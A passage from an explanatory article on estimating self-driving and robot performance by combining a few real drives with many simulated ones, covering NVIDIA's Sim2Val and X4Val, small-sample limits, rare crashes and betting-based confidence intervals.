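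Here $F_i$ is the result of real drive *i*, $G_i$ is the simulated result for the same scene, and $G'_j$ is the simulated result for one of *k* extra scenes. The weight $\beta$ was 0.8 in the example. If all the scenes are drawn at random from the same roads, the two simulated averages have the same expected value, however inaccurate the simulator is. The correction therefore has an expected value of zero for any weight fixed in advance, so the estimate is unbiased.

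A poor simulator does make the correction noisier, so the weight should depend on how well the simulated results track the real ones. The best weight, and the variance it leads to, are

$$\beta = \frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}(G,F)}{\text{Var}(G)}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(F)$$

Var(*F*) measures how much the real results differ from scene to scene, and $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Without a simulator, the variance of the average would be Var(*F*)/*n*. The same formula can be rearranged to

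$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \text{Var}(F)\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{n+k}\right)$$

The simulator predicts a share $\rho^2$ of the variation between scenes, and the method averages that share over all *n* + *k* scenes. It averages the rest over only the *n* real drives. With perfect correlation, each extra simulated scene would reduce the variance as much as another real drive. NVIDIA's main experiment used 138 real drives and 781 extra simulated scenes, so at best it could match the precision of 919 real drives, with 85% less variance than the 138 real drives alone.

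The table applies the formula to those numbers of scenes.

| Correlation | Variance cut | Equivalent real drives | The same, with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 149 | 152 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 175 | 184 |
| 0.7 | 42% | 236 | 271 |
| 0.9 | 69% | 443 | 726 |
| 0.99 | 83% | 826 | about 6,900 |
| 1 | 85% | 919 | no limit |

A simulator's usefulness here depends on the correlation between its results and real ones, which must be high to save many real drives. At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited simulation would save only a quarter of them. Waabi's path comparison measures something else, since a constant offset lowers Waabi's score but doesn't affect the correlation.

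### 138 drives doing the work of 807

NVIDIA tested the method on road recordings of one end-to-end policy. NVIDIA's internal simulator rebuilds recorded drives, as AlpaSim does. Each simulated run replays 2 seconds of the recording and then lets the policy drive for 8 seconds. Besides the 138 intersection scenes, 75 curve scenes had both a real and a simulated result, and another 423 had only a simulated one. The last column of the table shows the number of real drives divided by the share of the variance that remained.

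| Scenes and metric | Real drives alone | Combined estimate | Variance cut | Equivalent real drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 10.56 m | 9.59 m | 82.9% | 807 |
| Curves, distance to nearest vehicle | 10.77 m | 11.94 m | 69.5% | 246 |
| Intersections, distance from lane centre | 0.71 m | 0.69 m | 81.7% | 754 |
| Curves, distance from lane centre | 0.64 m | 0.66 m | 74.3% | 292 |

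In the first row, the variance fell from 1.0374 to 0.1776, a factor of 5.84, so 138 paired drives gave an estimate as precise as about 807 real drives alone would. *Sim2Val* reports a correlation of 0.995 for this row, which would make them equivalent to 870, but the variances imply a correlation of about 0.988. In the last row, the printed variances (0.0038 and 0.0003) imply a 92% reduction, but the formula allows at most 85%, so one of them is probably a misprint.

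Even with a correlation of 0.988, the simulator can be wrong about individual scenes. The real distances at intersections had a standard deviation of about 12 metres, because some intersections are empty and others crowded, so the simulator's typical error in a single scene was nearly 2 metres even after the best scaling. That error hardly affects the average, but in a tight scene it can be the difference between a comfortable gap and a collision.

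*Sim2Val* does not report how much compute its simulations used. The 1,417 scenes add up to about 3 hours of closed-loop driving, which would take 16 GPU-hours at the 5 GPU-seconds per simulated second estimated earlier for AlpaSim. Reconstructing the scenes would take far longer, 1,400 to 2,800 hours at the one to two hours per scene that NAVSIM's second version needed. The scenes could, however, be reused to test later releases of the software.

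An appendix works out how to split a budget between real and simulated drives. If a real drive costs $c_f$ and a simulated one $c_g$, the best number of simulated scenes per real drive, counting the paired ones, is

$$\frac{n+k}{n} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\sqrt{\frac{c_f}{c_g}}$$

If a real drive costs 100 times as much as a simulated one, this gives 21 simulated scenes per real drive at a correlation of 0.9, and 6 at 0.5. NVIDIA's intersection test used 6.7 simulated scenes per real drive. Its correlation was so high that this ratio would be best only if real and simulated drives cost about the same, so more simulation would probably have helped.

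### Open-loop scores and a walking robot

Any score that takes little compute can replace the simulator's score in the formula. NVIDIA's team also used open-loop scores to help estimate the IDM planner's closed-loop scores in nuPlan. Of the intersection scenes, 565 had both scores and up to 1,320 had only the open-loop score. The open-loop scores reduced the variance of the estimate by up to 22%. The reduction rose to 35% when a small neural network first predicted the closed-loop score from the open-loop score and features of the scene.

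Dauner and colleagues had found that open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving poorly, and some of the correlations here were also low, such as 0.43 for the rate of near misses (less than a second to collision). An open-loop score that is too weak to rank planners can still reduce the number of closed-loop runs needed. But this test used nuPlan's closed-loop score in place of real driving results, so it provides no evidence about driving on real roads.

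The third experiment tested a four-legged robot, and the simulator was almost no use for predicting its real performance. The robot had to walk at a commanded velocity for 2 seconds, and the metric was how far it strayed from that velocity. Across 200 paired tests, the correlation between the simulated and real errors was 0.07, so adding 400 simulated runs cut the variance of the estimate by only 0.3%.

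A learned prediction helped here too, raising the correlation to 0.62, but training it used 50 of the 200 pairs. The best version cut the variance by 6%, about as much as 13 more real tests would have. *Sim2Val* says that matching it would have taken 38% more tests. That figure apparently comes from comparing 200 tests with the 145 that the formula requires at the higher correlation, without counting the 50 used for training.

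### What small samples do to the guarantee

According to *Sim2Val*, the combined estimate can do no worse than real drives alone if it uses the ideal weight. Testers don't know that weight and have to estimate it from the same few real drives, which adds error.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated how large that error is for a closely related estimator. If the results follow a normal distribution, the simulator helps only when the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. For the robot's 200 tests, the threshold is 0.071 and the measured correlation was 0.073, so the tiny gain may not be real. For 138 drives, the threshold is 0.086, and the correlation for NVIDIA's driving simulator is well above that. With 138 drives, even a completely uninformative simulator would raise the variance by less than 1%.

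The confidence interval is a bigger problem. Mani and colleagues show that when testers reuse the same data to set the weight, the usual variance formula always indicates an improvement, even when the true error has grown. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the intervals from *Sim2Val* using one simulator in place of reality, and found that they contained the true average less often as the number of simulated runs grew.

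Their own method, SureSim, always uses a weight of 1 and builds intervals that are valid for any number of trials. In tests with a robot arm and 60 paired trials, it saved about a quarter of the real trials when the correlation was 0.72, a fifth when it was 0.59, and none when it was −0.05. At a correlation of 0.72, the variance formula above predicts a saving of 48%, so the fixed weight and the stricter guarantee together roughly halve the saving.

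### Averages and rare crashes

Distance to the nearest vehicle has a value in every scene, but most drives contain no crash, which weakens the method in two ways. First, yes-or-no results correlate poorly when one answer is rare. In the previous section's invented table of 1,000 paired scenes, the simulated and real verdicts agreed 98% of the time, but their correlation was only 0.51, so even unlimited simulation would cut the variance of the estimated failure rate by 26%.

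The other is that the real sample may contain no failures. If none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash, the real results don't vary, the estimated weight is zero, and the method gives a crash rate of zero with a variance of zero. But 138 clean drives can't rule out a crash rate of 2% per scene.

Henderson and Pasupathy (2026), in *Combining Control Variates and Likelihood Ratios for Variance Reduction in Simulation*, measured the same weakening in a model of a queue. They estimated the chance that the twentieth customer waits longer than a given limit, using the average arrival and service times as control variates. The control variates cut the variance by about a third for a limit that half the customers exceed and by 12% for one that 5% exceed, but raised it slightly for one that 1% exceed. Other control variates might work better at high limits, since averages carry little information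 about extreme waits.

*Importance sampling* worked much better for rare events. It generates dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur and gives each a correspondingly smaller weight. With 100,000 runs, it cut the variance for the 1% event to about a quarter. A simulator can do this, but testers can't make more drivers run red lights on public roads, so they would have to stage such cases on a track.

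NVIDIA's researchers do not apply the method to rare events, and they describe testing those events as a critical, separate part of validation. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Even if a simulator could predict deaths as well as it predicted distances at intersections, a sixfold saving would still leave about 1.5 billion miles, which is too many to drive.

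### Extra scenes from the wrong roads

The estimate is unbiased only if the extra simulated scenes come from the same distribution as the real ones. Companies tend to save the interesting scenes, as *Sim2Val* acknowledges. Suppose the 1,000 extra scenes in the opening example had come from a library of close calls and averaged 8 metres instead of 12. The estimate would be 9 + 0.8 × (8 − 11), or 6.6 metres, and simulating more scenes from that library would make the wrong answer look more certain. The error is larger with a better simulator, because the method gives its results more weight.

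NVIDIA's published figures pass a rough check for this problem. If both sets of scenes came from the same distribution, the corrections should be no larger than chance could plausibly produce. The largest correction, which added 1.17 metres to the distance on curves, was about 1.2 times the size that chance typically produces.

Each new release of the policy also needs its own real drives, both to supply the real-world average and to measure the correlation again. All of NVIDIA's pairs came from one policy, and another policy's real and simulated results might correlate less well, even with the same simulator. In AETHER's tests, for example, UniAD and VAD lost different shares of their detection scores on the same rendered images.

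### X4Val: learning from older versions and other countries

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 follow-up from NVIDIA, relaxes the need for paired drives. It trains a network to predict the real result from readily available information about a scene, and uses that prediction in place of the simulator's. The training data can come from older software, other regions or a simulator, because real drives with the current policy are then used to correct the network's errors. To use every real drive for both training and correction, the method splits the drives into groups, trains on all but one group, corrects with the group left out, and repeats this for each group.

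In one test, Luo and colleagues treated Germany as a new market for a policy trained in the United States. The metric was the open-loop error in the policy's planned position after 3 seconds. They used no simulation. Instead, they trained the network to predict this error from features of the front-camera image and the car's speed and acceleration, using the policy's US results and some German ones. They then applied it to 86,848 German scenes that had no results. The variance of the estimate was 15% to 20% lower than with the German results alone.

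The other test dealt with changing software. The network learned from five earlier versions of a policy, with 1,000 evaluated scenes each, and the newest version had 200. It cut the variance by 38.4%, which made 200 scenes about as precise as 325 would be without it. The method from *Sim2Val*, which in this test learned only from the newest version's scenes, cut it by about 34%, so the data from earlier versions added only a little. The weight mattered far more. When Luo and colleagues fixed the older method's weight at 1, the variance rose to 2.8 times that of real data alone, because only 257 extra scenes were available and their own scatter was added to the estimate in full.

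The "real" result in the second test was a closed-loop run in the AlpaSim simulator, so neither test measured a policy in control of a real car. The only physical trials used a robot arm stacking blocks. The method estimates only averages, and its real drives and extra scenes must come from the roads where the car will operate.

### Betting on the next drive

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that X4Val's intervals are guaranteed only for large samples. Their method needs no pairs, and its intervals are valid for any number of trials. Before each real trial, it bets against every possible value of the true average, such as a failure rate of 5%. If a value is correct, no strategy for betting against it makes a profit on average. Once the bets against a value have multiplied the starting stake by 20, the method rules that value out. The remaining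 values form a 95% interval.

The simulators determine only the direction and size of the bets, and those that predict the real results better gain influence. Bad simulators lead to losing bets, which leave the interval wide but still valid. In tests on artificial data and three kinds of robot, but no cars, the intervals were about half as wide as those of the comparison methods. With 30 trials or fewer, they were about a third narrower.

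The betting rules are also why simulation can't replace crash-free miles. In a bet against a crash rate of *r* per drive, one crash-free drive can multiply the stake by at most 1/(1 − *r*), however good the simulators are. After *n* such drives the stake has grown by a factor of at most $(1-r)^{-n}$, so it can reach 20 times its starting value only when $(1-r)^n$ falls to 0.05. That is Kalra and Paddock's formula at 95% confidence, and for the human death rate it again gives 275 million miles.
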